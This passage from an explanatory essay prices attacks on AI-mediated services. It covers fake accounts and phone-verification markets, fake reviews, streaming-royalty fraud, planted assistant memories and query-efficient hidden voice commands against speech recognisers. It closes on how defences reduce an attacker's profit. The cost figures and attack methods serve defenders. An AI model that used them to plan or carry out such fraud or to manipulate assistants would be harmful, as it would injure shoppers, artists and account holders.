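Google's policy covers only Google's own search, including its AI answers, so it doesn't protect a ChatGPT user whose assistant has stored a planted memory. It also works poorly against Reddit comments, because pushing Reddit down the results would punish Reddit rather than the marketer who wrote the comment. According to Antipov, Reddit told reporters that it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns, and that it may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human is behind them. Such a check wouldn't stop a marketer who types each comment by hand.

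Microsoft says Copilot has filters that block known forms of injected instruction and a settings page where users can read and delete stored memories. The page helps only people who think to check it, and someone who clicked a button weeks ago has no particular reason to do so. Even if they do check, a stored line calling some company a trusted source may not look suspicious.

OpenAI said it had removed the cloned Russell & Bromley shops from its search index. This protects shoppers from those copies, but a criminal can put another copy at a new address. In response to Podqi's test, Google pointed out that Gemini shows links so that users can check its answers. But the link to a fake shop is itself the danger, and a shopper who opens it may see only a convincing copy. Podqi gives more useful advice, which is to go to the brand's main website and find the regional shop from there.

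Providers could also stop their assistants from using pages that the public can edit. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Co-STORM by blocking eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. An automated grader's average score for the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still conclude that blocking makes the reports worse. They argue that the grader mostly measured how well the model wrote and could easily miss the loss of first-hand advice. They may be right, but the scores are not evidence for it. A provider could test this by asking people who had bought a kettle on the assistant's advice, with or without the blocking, whether they were still happy with it a few months later.

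## Pricing an attack

Thomas Germain planted his false page about hot-dog eating in about 20 minutes, so the attack cost him almost nothing. The kettle seller needs 200 accounts that look like real shoppers, each with a phone number, an internet connection and some believable activity. An operator can estimate the cost of these accounts by filling in the same list of expenses as a careful seller.

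### The cost sheet

The sheet covers one-off work, running costs, replacements for whatever the operator detects and removes, and the expense of turning a success into usable money. It might look like this for three different attackers:

| Cost | Kettle seller | Thief with a cloned voice | Maker of an altered podcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off work | Learning how the shop's lists work; writing software to run the accounts | Setting up cloning software; practising on their own bank account | Skilled work to adapt the method; up to two hours on two graphics processors per recording |
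| Running costs | Phone verifications, network addresses, labour | Finding victims, their banks and recordings of their voices | Getting people to play the podcast |
| Replacement after detection | New accounts for those the shop closes | A new victim when the bank locks an account | A new recording when the operator changes the model |
| Turning success into money | Almost nothing, since the shop pays for the kettles as usual | Someone to receive the stolen money and pass it on | Finding a buyer or a use for stolen calendars and emails |

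The cost of an attack includes the attacker's own time, even if nobody is paid for it, because a seller who spends 20 hours writing software could have spent those hours selling kettles.

One-off work costs less per success if the attacker can reuse it. Write *F* for the one-off cost, *N* for the number of successes it leads to, *c* for the cost of one attempt and *p* for the chance that an attempt works. Each success then costs

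$$\frac{F}{N} + \frac{c}{p}$$

If adapting AudioHijack to a new model took $5,000 of skilled work (an invented figure), that would add $500 to the cost of each success for an attacker who succeeded ten times and $5 for one who succeeded 1,000 times. A change to the model could end the attack early, so the attacker has to guess the number of successes, *N*, before spending the money.

The last row of the sheet, the share kept by the people who pass on the stolen money, can be expensive for a thief. If they keep 30%, the thief has to steal $10,000 to end up with $7,000.

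### The price of a phone verification

Many sites text a code to the phone number of anyone who opens an account, partly to stop people from opening thousands. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues studied the businesses that sell a way around this check in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025). The buyer registers with one of the seller's numbers, and the seller passes on the code. The researchers built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of one such verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

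According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, the team found 17 vendors and ranked them by visits to their websites between March and May 2023. The top ten had 98% of the visits, and the top vendor had 44%. The price index includes only vendors from the top ten that made their prices and stock freely available and sold verifications of similar quality to the others'. The *Methodology* says the index has five vendors, while the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* says it has four at any one time, with others in reserve.

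The index therefore describes the openly advertised part of the market, and its averages depend on what vendors have in stock. If they list 9,000 verifications at 10 cents and 1,000 at $1, the average is 19 cents, whether or not anyone buys the cheap ones.

These were some of the average prices in the year to July 2025:

| Country | Price of one verification | Platform | Price of one verification |
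|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Each country has both, so comparing them with Britain doesn't show which matters more. A vendor can use one SIM card on hundreds of platforms, which helps explain why most prices are so low. Sales for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram cover the cost of the card, so sales for other platforms are mostly profit.

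An attacker needs Japanese verifications only if the accounts must look Japanese. A thousand verifications would cost $4,930 in Japan and $100 in Britain, so an attacker trying to influence a site that ignores the country of registration will buy British ones.

That difference may also explain why prices rose before elections on some platforms. The researchers examined prices on eight platforms during the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but they found no link with elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a foreign number may give the user away, whereas few people can tell where a Facebook account was registered.

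The researchers think demand from influence operations probably caused the rise, but a shortage of local numbers would also raise prices, and some buyers may have been ordinary marketers. The rise is a possible warning sign for election officials but hardly a deterrent, since a 15% rise on $1.02 adds only about $150 to the cost of 1,000 WhatsApp accounts.

When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% with another. They attributed much of the difference to virtual numbers, which companies can buy cheaply by the thousand and platforms have learned to recognise. A number on a physical SIM card is much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's. Buyers who have to pay for failed attempts get a better deal from the less reliable provider only if it charges less than a quarter of the other's price. A failed registration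 can also lead a platform to ban the buyer's network address.

### What became of the vendors

The market has lost some large suppliers since the researchers collected their data. A Russian law banned registering accounts for third parties, and from September 2025 vendors suspended verifications for Russian numbers. The University of Cambridge notes that vendors operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

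In October 2025, European police closed a service that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests. Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation* adds that police seized 40,000 active SIM cards and hundreds of thousands of others, and froze €431,000 in bank accounts and $333,000 in cryptocurrency. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* links the service to more than 49 million accounts. Even if the service had used 500,000 cards in all, each would have produced nearly 100 accounts on average. It isn't clear whether this service was among the index's vendors.

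SMS-Activate, which The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) names as one of the providers in the Cambridge study, closed without notice two months later. VerifySMS's *The SMS-Activate Shutdown* dates the closure to 22 December. Twoline's *What Happened to SMS-Activate?* (2026) suggests that a combination of payment, supply and regulatory problems caused it. Both accounts come from businesses in the same trade as SMS-Activate, and neither establishes the cause.

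Buyers still have alternatives. *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (September 2026) reported that Russian and Chinese companies were offering temporary UK numbers for verification codes, although Britain had passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. Some customers only want to keep their own number private when they shop or date online. Russia may restrict supply further. Its planned rules could remove half of the country's SIM card sellers, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Anti-Fraud 3.0 introduces stricter mobile SIM controls in Russia*.

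No one seems to have published a measurement of how these closures affected prices. The index changes daily, so an operator should look up the current price instead of relying on last year's average.

### Buying the activity ready-made

An attacker can also pay someone else to run the accounts. In the 2025 test by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, suppliers delivered 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views. The researchers give the price as €252, but they give the same total for a separate test with adverts, whose two parts cost €130 and €121, so the price of the main purchase is uncertain. Even at four times €252, each action would have cost only about one cent.

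Views are even cheaper, at 156,000 for €10 on X. In an earlier round of the same tests, in 2022, €10 bought an average of about 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments, according to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index.

The table shows what basic fake accounts cost on each platform in 2025, and how much the platforms removed:

| Platform | Price of a basic account, in euro cents | Accounts gone after five weeks | Fake activity left after four weeks |
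|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |

The researchers give two different figures for the activity left on TikTok.

The price of activity that lasts is the purchase price divided by the share that remains. A like that was still there after four weeks cost 2.3 times the advertised price on X, which removed the most, and exactly the advertised price on Bluesky. When likes cost a cent or less, even the increase on X is too small to discourage many buyers.

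Four weeks may also be the wrong period. A burst of likes can push a post to more people on its first day, and removing the likes a month later doesn't undo that. Suppliers delivered about 96% of orders within three days in 2024 but 76.5% in 2025, and this slowdown may hurt buyers who want early reach more than the later removals do.

Orders can also fail completely. In the test with adverts, the researchers bought fake comments for their own adverts. After three days, TikTok showed none of them, so the price per displayed comment there was infinite. Facebook showed less than 1% of the order, while Instagram showed more than three times as many comments as the researchers had ordered.

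Most buyers probably spend little. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced payments to some of the suppliers. One supplier, probably based in Russia, received $265,261 in 681 payments over about two years, or roughly $390 each. Another received 1,307 payments averaging $95. A single payment may combine money from several customers, so the typical order could be smaller.

### What a useful account costs

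Phone verification gets an account through registration, but it doesn't give the account a history or stop the service from closing it. Shops that sell ready-made accounts charge extra for such qualities. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop with separate listings for new TikTok accounts, accounts that have passed an identity check and accounts with 1,000 followers. Another shop charges between £5 and €300 for accounts that can run Google adverts.

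Even political operators buy accounts this way. *#PuppetMaster* (Fulde-Hardy, 2026) traced Facebook accounts in a Chinese influence operation to a seller who was probably in Bangladesh.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found ready-made Instagram accounts for under one cent, even though the average Instagram verification cost ten cents. Bulk sellers probably use the cheapest phone numbers they can find, in any country, and their accounts may not last long.

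The kettle seller also needs network addresses, because 200 shoppers connecting from the same address look suspicious. Attackers can rent other people's addresses. Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026) describes an operation against a website that allegedly offered criminals addresses in 102 countries after malware gave it access to the owners' connections.

Suppose registering with the kettle seller's shop costs as much as registering with Amazon. A thousand verifications at $0.12 each cost $120. Assuming 20% of the accounts survive long enough to be useful, the seller gets 200 useful accounts at $0.60 each, excluding subscriptions and labour.

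To include the other expenses, write *v* for the price of a verification and *w* for the work on each new account. Let *s* be the share of accounts that survive, and *m* what the seller spends only on the survivors. A useful account then costs

$$\frac{v + w}{s} + m$$

Dividing by *s* includes the cost of replacing the accounts that the shop closes. Suppose that making each account look real takes five minutes at $6 an hour, or $0.50, and that a network address costs $0.50 for the month. Each useful account costs $3.60. The seller needs 200 of them, plus 20 hours of preparation at $15 an hour, so the campaign costs $1,020. The table shows what happens when one input changes:

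| Change | Cost of a useful account | Cost of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.60 | $1,020 |
| Network addresses cost twice as much | $4.10 | $1,120 |
| Verifications cost twice as much | $4.20 | $1,140 |
| Preparation takes twice as long | $3.60 | $1,320 |
| Each account takes twice as much work | $6.10 | $1,520 |
| Half as many accounts survive | $6.70 | $1,640 |

The share of accounts that survive affects the campaign's cost most, because the seller loses what was spent on verification and labour whenever the shop closes an account. The campaign would exceed the seller's $2,000 budget if fewer than about 8% of accounts survived.

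The assumed 20% is close to the 18% of accounts that remained on X in the 2025 test. The campaign would cost about $530 at TikTok's rate of 96% and $3,500 at VKontakte's rate of 4%. These rates are for social network accounts that had already delivered fake activity, so a shop should measure its own.

Verification could still become the largest expense if the shop accepted only Japanese numbers. At $4.93 per number, with everything else unchanged, the campaign would cost about $5,800.

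Subscriptions can matter even more, depending on when the attacker has to pay. Suppose a royalty fraudster has the same costs and needs 200 accounts on a music service that charges $10 a month. If the fraudster can wait to see which accounts survive before paying for subscriptions, each useful account costs $13.60 in the first month. If the fraudster has to pay for all 1,000 accounts at registration, each useful account costs $53.60.

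### The price of a query

An attacker who prepares a hidden voice command by trial and error may need thousands of queries but hardly any accounts. Companies such as Google sell speech recognition to developers, and an attacker can use the same service to test altered recordings. In *ALIF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) put the price of 300,000 queries to Google at about $1,200, or 0.4 cents each. Earlier attacks needed around 1,500 queries to produce one working recording, which would cost about $6 at that price.

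Those attacks adjust the sound wave directly, and many small changes to the wave barely affect what the recogniser transcribes. ALIF instead uses a text-to-speech program, which first converts text into numbers that represent its linguistic content. ALIF changes these numbers, generates the speech, and checks whether the recogniser still transcribes the intended command. These changes affect the recogniser's decision more directly, so the search takes fewer attempts. People hear only a kind of stuttering they can't understand.

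In tests that sent audio files to four commercial recognition services, ALIF needed an average of 35 queries per recording and had an average success rate of at least 95.8%. That reduces the cost of a recording from $6 to 14 cents. A version for playing through a loudspeaker succeeded 81.3% of the time and needed 73.3% fewer queries than earlier attacks. If those attacks also needed 1,500 queries, this version needed about 400, which would cost $1.60.

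The saving is small, since someone who earns $30 an hour makes $6 in 12 minutes. It matters more when an update to the recogniser breaks the recordings and the attacker has to repeat the whole search. Cheng and colleagues report that ALIF's recordings still worked after updates in their tests.

On a live service, a rejected query can cost far more than its price, because it may expose the attacker or close the account. Let *q* be the price of a query, *r* the chance that a rejection leads to the loss of the account, and *A* the cost of replacing it. A rejected query costs an average of

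$$q + rA$$

If the account cost $3.60 and one rejection in 20 gets it closed, each rejection costs about 18 cents on top of the price of the query. A failed call costs a thief with a cloned voice much more. If three hours of research on a victim are worth $60 and the bank locks the account after three failures, each one uses up $20 of research.

An attack that makes fewer queries can therefore cost more. Suppose a query costs 0.4 cents and a rejection costs another $1. A search that makes 1,500 queries and gets ten rejections costs $16, while one that makes 35 queries and gets 20 rejections costs just over $20. An attacker can avoid most rejections with a transfer attack, trying only the best recordings on the live service. Testers who publish a query count should also report how many queries the service rejected and whether it closed or restricted the account.

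## Judging whether an attack pays

The kettle seller's campaign would cost about $1,020, but the shop can't tell from the cost alone whether to expect the campaign. The seller also has to consider how likely it is to work, how much a success would earn, and what would happen if the shop found out.

### The profit formula

Suppose an attacker makes *n* attempts. Write *p* for the end-to-end success rate and *r* for the average revenue from a success. Let *F* be the fixed cost, *c* the running cost of one attempt, *k* the chance of getting caught and *L* the loss if that happens. The expected profit is

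$$E = npr - F - nc - kL$$

The attacker breaks even when this is zero. Solving for the success rate gives

$$p^* = \frac{c}{r} + \frac{F + kL}{nr}$$

The break-even rate is never below *c*/*r*, however many attempts the attacker makes. If each attempt costs $1 and a success brings in $50, an attack that works less than 2% of the time loses money at any scale. More attempts also tend to raise *k*. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the attacker, 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of doing so.

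The kettle seller's whole campaign counts as one attempt. Preparation costs $300 and the accounts cost $720. If the campaign works, the seller hopes for 500 extra sales at $8 each, or $4,000. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the shop bans the seller, who would then lose $5,000 of future profit. The break-even rate is

$$p^* = \frac{720}{4000} + \frac{300 + 0.2 \times 5000}{4000} \approx 0.51$$

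The campaign therefore has to work slightly more than half the time to break even. But a place in the top ten might bring only ten sales, as in the earlier estimate. Revenue would then be $80 and the break-even rate about 2,500%. A rate above 100% means that the attack would lose money even if it worked every time.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives a shorter version of the same condition, that the average gain must exceed the cost. He averages the gain over all attempts, including failures, and includes the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Someone who looks only at successful attacks will usually overestimate the profit.

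### A fraud that paid for years

Michael Smith, the musician who used software to play AI-generated songs, emailed himself a forecast of his income on 20 October 2017. The indictment in his case, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), quotes the email. He had 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 bot accounts, for a total of 1,040 bot accounts. Each could play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 altogether. At an estimated half a cent per play, he expected $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year.

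That comes to about $95 per bot account in 30 days. If a subscription cost $10 a month, the number of daily plays needed to cover it would be

$$\frac{10}{30 \times 0.005} \approx 67$$

Each of Smith's accounts could play 636 songs a day, more than nine times the 67 needed to cover its subscription. At that rate, an account starts a new song roughly every two and a quarter minutes, day and night, which no human listener does. But it could play 67 songs of that length in about two and a half hours, no longer than a keen customer might listen.

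Smith typically bought family plans, which cost less per person. If they brought the fee down to $2.50 per account, 17 plays a day would cover it. But half a cent per play may have been too high. In February 2024 he wrote that his music had earned $12 million from more than 4 billion plays since 2019, or about 0.3 cents each. At that rate, a $10 subscription needs about 111 plays a day to break even.

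Many of the difficulties that reduce *p* and *r* in other attacks hardly affected Smith, because the streaming services paid ordinary royalties on each fake play they failed to detect.

He was limited mainly by the number of songs he had, because his own catalogue was small and heavy play of any one song attracted attention. He first used a music publicist's catalogue, then offered fake plays to other musicians for a fee or a share of their royalties, but neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company and a music promoter. Under a contract signed in February 2019, the company would supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the revenue from them, whichever was greater.

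The AI songs didn't earn Smith more per play, but they let him make more plays with less risk of detection. A billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs would mean at least 10,000 plays each, not "a couple" as prosecutors argued in the indictment. But if Smith had 300,000 songs, 4 billion plays over five years would come to only about seven per song per day.

By June 2019, he was telling his partners that the fraud earned about $110,000 a month, slightly more than his 2017 forecast of $99,216. Each of the two partners received 10%.

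### How Smith was caught

In March 2018, a distributor, which delivers musicians' recordings to streaming services, warned Smith that one of his songs showed signs of fake plays. That October, the distributor told him that several services had reported him and that it planned to remove all his releases. In March 2019, one of the streaming services concluded that he had committed fraud. He denied everything and carried on.

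In March and April 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes some US songwriters' royalties, stopped paying Smith and confronted him. His representatives replied that he had written the songs himself. Prosecutors don't explain in the indictment which of these events, if any, led to the criminal case. But Smith stayed in business for about five years after the 2018 warning, so a service could detect fake plays without ending the fraud.

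Each fake play took a tiny amount from a pool shared by many artists, so no single artist had much reason to investigate. Smith's lawyers later asked for probation, arguing partly that the harm to each artist was negligible, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?* Prosecutors wanted at least 46 months in prison, and the US Probation Office suggested 24.

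On 6 October 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $8,091,843.64. In 2024 he had faced three charges, each carrying up to 20 years, according to Music Business Worldwide's *This US musician allegedly generated $10m using bots*. He then pleaded guilty to one charge with a maximum of five years, according to The Washington Times (2026).

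### Reconciling the figures

Published accounts of the case differ on how many accounts Smith had and how much he earned. Your EDM's *US Musician Jailed for 18 Months Over $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud* (2026) reports that prosecutors estimated his total earnings at over $14 million, including more than $8 million in fraudulent royalties. Leong (2026), in *AI Music Fraudster Forced To Face The Music With 18-Month Sentence*, still gives more than $10 million in royalties. Most of the numbers are compatible, because they measure different things:

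| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1,040 accounts | Bot accounts in October 2017 | Smith's email |
| Over 1,000 accounts | Bot accounts in use simultaneously at the fraud's height | Indictment |
| Up to 10,000 accounts | Active bot accounts at certain times | Indictment |
| $1.3 million spent | Transfers to a debit card service, about 2020 to 2023 | Indictment |
| Over $10 million received | Fraudulent royalties alleged in 2024 | Indictment |
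| $12 million received | Royalties since 2019 | Smith's email |
| Over $14 million received | All earnings, including those not counted as fraudulent | Your EDM |
| $8,091,843.64 | Amount he must forfeit | Sentence |

An account can be active without playing music at a given moment, which may explain the gap between 1,000 and 10,000 accounts. The spending figure fits either number, since $1.3 million over four years would pay for about 2,700 accounts at $10 a month, or 10,800 at $2.50. That figure leaves out the cost of the songs, the cloud computers, the bulk email accounts and the people Smith paid to register bot accounts, as well as all spending before 2020.

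The forfeiture is the safest figure for the proceeds of the fraud because it was part of the plea deal. If the two partners took a fifth of it, the accounts cost $1.3 million and other expenses came to about $200,000, about $5 million remains.

If someone thinking of copying Smith would pay $1 million to avoid 18 months in prison, getting caught would cost them $9.1 million, including the $8.1 million forfeiture. The formula then gives the fraud a positive expected profit if the chance of getting caught is below 55%. When Smith started, US prosecutors had never brought a criminal case over streaming fraud, so he could reasonably have thought the chance of prison was close to zero. His case raises that estimate for anyone who tries it now, though nobody knows by how much.

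### The market for fake reviews

A seller who buys fake reviews depends on real shoppers, so the return is less certain than Smith's. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) measured this return using products whose sellers were openly looking for reviewers.

Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups that anyone could find by searching. On an average day in 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups, with around 16,000 members each. Facebook periodically deleted groups, but they soon reappeared. Research assistants picked posts more or less at random and found the products on Amazon. Between October 2019 and June 2020 they identified about 1,500 products, then tracked their reviews, prices and sales ranks.

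The reviewer buys the product, leaves a five-star review and gets a full refund through PayPal. About 15% of the products came with an additional payment, which averaged $6.24. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, the seller gives away the product and loses about $4.37 in sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's 8% commission. The review therefore costs $19.37. An ordinary sale brings in $8 after the commission, the same as for the kettle seller, so the number of extra sales needed to pay for one review is

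$$\frac{15 + 4.37}{25 - 15 - 2} \approx 2.4$$

If the product cost $20 to make, the seller would need about eight extra sales. Fake reviews therefore suit cheaply made products with high margins. A bad review of a rival's $25 product would cost about $27, because the attacker has to pay the full price, and the rival's lost sales might go to other competitors. He et al. consider this a reason why fake negative reviews are unlikely in this market.

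Most of the sellers were promoting products that were already well rated. The median product had 45 reviews and an average rating of 4.5 stars, though earlier fake reviews may have contributed to that. After the sellers began recruiting reviewers, the average rating of new reviews peaked at 4.5 stars, up from 4.3, and the number of weekly reviews nearly doubled. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20.

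These changes don't prove that the reviews caused the extra sales. Many sellers also cut their prices and bought more adverts, and some of the extra buyers were the paid reviewers themselves. To isolate the reviews' effect, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. They compared 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting reviewers around that time, and so gained few reviews, with about 1,300 whose sellers had recruited at other times. They matched the two groups statistically because the 74 products were older and had lower recent ratings.

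Amazon gives its best-selling products the lowest rank numbers. Relative to the comparison group, the products that kept their fake reviews ended up with better ranks. He et al. put the difference at 45.5%, but their estimate of −0.375 on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a rank number about 31% lower. The result is still good evidence that fake reviews increased sales, although the comparison group had only 74 products and rank doesn't directly measure units sold.

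The benefit was temporary. Ratings began to fall within a few weeks, and sales dropped after recruitment stopped, though the products kept their better positions in search results for at least two months. The share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruitment began, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after recruitment ended. This suggests many buyers got something worse than they expected. The version published in *Marketing Science* in 2022 likewise concludes that the products with fake reviews were mostly low-quality.

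Amazon deleted about 43% of the products' reviews, after an average delay of more than 100 days. By then, the seller had usually collected most of the extra revenue. A seller who bought five reviews of the $25 product would need about 12 extra sales to break even. At four extra sales a week, that would take three weeks if none of the buyers were paid reviewers. Removing a fake review after three months may therefore do little to reduce the seller's profit, though this calculation leaves out the risk of a ban.

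Sites may also have mixed incentives to act faster. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, modelled Amazon's market and concluded that fake reviews shift sales to dishonest sellers and harm both the platform and its customers. But removing fake reviews without telling customers costs the platform more revenue in the short run than any other policy they considered, according to a summary by UCLA Anderson Review. The platform loses its commission on the inflated sales, and customers have no reason to trust the remaining reviews more.

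### A hidden voice command as a business

Suppose the stranger with a popular video, from the earlier threat model, wants smart speakers to order a $15 product and makes $5 on each sale. The stranger spends $1,000 on equipment and a month's work worth $2,400, pays half a cent for each genuine viewing, and gets a million viewings. In 5% of them, the right speaker is in the room with voice shopping turned on. The hidden command works 6% of the time, as in the earlier example, which results in 3,000 orders. Owners cancel or return 90% of these orders.

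Only 0.03% of viewings lead to a sale that lasts, so the revenue is $1,500 and the costs are $8,400. More paid viewings wouldn't help, because *c*/*r* is 0.1%, which is already more than three times the success rate. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, before any loss from getting caught:

| Change | Revenue | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500 | $8,400 | −$6,900 |
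| The command works twice as often | $3,000 | $8,400 | −$5,400 |
| Twice as many viewers have the right speaker | $3,000 | $8,400 | −$5,400 |
| Ten times as many paid viewings | $15,000 | $53,400 | −$38,400 |
| Nobody cancels | $15,000 | $8,400 | $6,600 |
| Ten million viewings at no cost | $15,000 | $3,400 | $11,600 |

Doubling the reliability of the hidden command would be a real technical advance, but the attack would still lose money. To profit, the stranger needs either a free audience or a result that owners can't reverse. Someone who already has ten million viewers can probably earn money from ordinary adverts, and the attack would put that income at risk. The money from the orders also goes to an identifiable seller, whose product would have far more cancellations than normal.

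Many published voice attacks do worse in this calculation. Opening a stranger's window earns nothing, so *r* is zero. Attacks that use a laser or close-range ultrasound reach one device at a time, so the attacker must pay for travel and equipment repeatedly.

### Why attackers leave many weaknesses alone

The hidden command is an example of a more general puzzle. Most internet users ignore a lot of security advice, yet most come to no obvious harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argue that someone who attacks a million people has to make a profit on average across all of them, so the usual picture of one attacker looking for one victim's weakest point is misleading.

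Some people use their dog's name as a password. An attacker who learned the name might occasionally get into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the accounts are worth. A weakness can therefore be real, and some of the people who have it can be worth robbing, without anyone finding a profitable way to exploit it.

Herley develops the argument by asking how an attacker would find the right victims. Let *v* be the small share of people who would be profitable, and *T* the share of attacks that have to succeed for the attacker to break even. The attacker chooses targets by visible signs, such as occupation or address. These signs pick out a share *t* of the profitable people and wrongly pick out a share *f* of everyone else. When *v* is small, the attack pays only if approximately

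$$\frac{t}{f} \ge \frac{T}{v}$$

Suppose a thief with a voice clone needs one success in 20 attempts, and one bank customer in 1,000 is profitable. The thief needs signs that are about 50 times as common among profitable customers as among others. By figures Herley cites, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among those without. With stricter signs, the thief would miss most of the profitable customers. The thief therefore does better to attack people whose wealth is easy to see, a point Herley also makes in an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*.

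An attacker also has to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs someone to receive the money and send it on by a route the bank can't reverse. Herley regards the supply of these people as the real limit on password theft. He also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its operators $2.7 million. These figures are old, but Smith received about three times as much without breaking into anyone's computer.

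Some of these limits do not apply to attacks that reach millions of people cheaply, but attacks on that scale are conspicuous, so they alert defenders and attract competitors.

An attack also has to be more profitable than the alternatives. If a month spent preparing altered recordings brings in $3,000 and a month of fake reviews brings in $6,000, a seller who can do either will choose the reviews. That may be the simplest reason investigators mostly find crude methods.

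Florêncio and Herley's argument explains the shortage of observed attacks without assuming that the services are secure. It doesn't show that any particular attack is unprofitable, because profitability depends on numbers that can change.

### Replies to the argument

The attacks might be happening without anyone noticing. Smith's fraud had already lasted for years by April 2023, when his music received 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music family plans, nearly nine times as many as Taylor Swift's. If investigators recognised only one in 100 attacks on an AI model, they would have a 5% chance of finding none out of about 300, so many attacks could have happened even if none are on record.

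Undetected attacks are more plausible against recommender systems and assistants' advice than against voice shopping. A large fraud using hidden commands would probably leave traces in a shop's accounts, because thousands of unwanted orders would produce complaints and refunds, whereas a shopper who gets a slightly worse recommendation has nothing to report.

Another objection is that many attackers don't want money. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) lists other motives, including curiosity, ideology, disruption and spying, but analyses only criminals seeking profit. Herley also treats financial and non-financial attacks separately, because an attacker who wants only a password or an embarrassing screenshot has finished once they get it. An abusive partner may spend nothing, and estimating revenue won't predict what they do. An operator should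 judge such cases by the harm to the victim and how easily the attacker can cause it.

Giving an assistant access to a person's accounts can also make an attack more profitable, even if its success rate stays the same. In the earlier podcast example, an altered recording with a million plays affected about 32 people. If adapting the attack costs $5,000, the attacker has to make about $156 from each victim to break even. A stolen calendar is unlikely to sell for that much, but an assistant with permission to send money could transfer more in a single payment. An operator that gives an assistant access to payments should therefore repeat the calculation before release, even if the model hasn't changed.

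Language models may also weaken the argument by reducing the work needed to study each target. Criminals have usually had to choose between attacking many people in the same way and studying a few closely. Carlini and colleagues argue that a language model could let criminals do both. They tested parts of this claim on about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

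A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords in the emails, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of its results were correct. The conventional search cost $1.50, while the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100. A more capable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also inferred from one man's emails that he was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Processing everyone's emails with that model would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least $13 per employee.

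In another test, the researchers paid $270 to have a model examine 200 little-used browser extensions, small programs that add features to a browser. It reported weaknesses in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of them serious. That is about $14 per real weakness, not counting the researchers' time. They still considered some of these attacks too expensive to use widely in 2025, but expected prices to fall. One cheap model they tested already cost less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price and was better at finding passwords.

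None of these experiments involved voice checks or recommender systems, but the same saving could apply there. The thief in the earlier voice-clone example researched 20 targets for three hours each to get one success, which cost $1,200 in labour at $20 an hour. If software reduced the thief's own work to ten minutes per target, a success would cost about $67 in labour. Even an account holding $500 would then be worth attacking, after the thief paid 30% to the people who move the money.

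Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model's mistakes matter little to criminals, because if 10% of attempts fail, the criminal loses only 10% of the value. That holds when a failure has no further consequences, but a failed call to a bank can lock the account or start an investigation, and their formula has no term for getting caught. Cheaper research also doesn't provide more people to receive stolen money. A thief who can find helpers for only ten transfers a month will mostly use better software to choose the ten richest victims.

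## Choosing defences by their effect on the attacker's profit

An operator doesn't have to make an attack impossible, because an attacker who wants money will usually stop when the attack loses it. Suppose the kettle seller's campaign works 70% of the time. With the revenue, costs and risk of a ban assumed earlier, the expected profit is $780, and any one of these changes would reduce it to zero:

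| What the shop changes | Now | Level at which the profit disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the campaign | 70% | About 51% |
| Extra sales from a success | 500 | About 360 |
| Cost of the accounts | $720 | $1,500 |
| Chance of a ban | 20% | About 36% |

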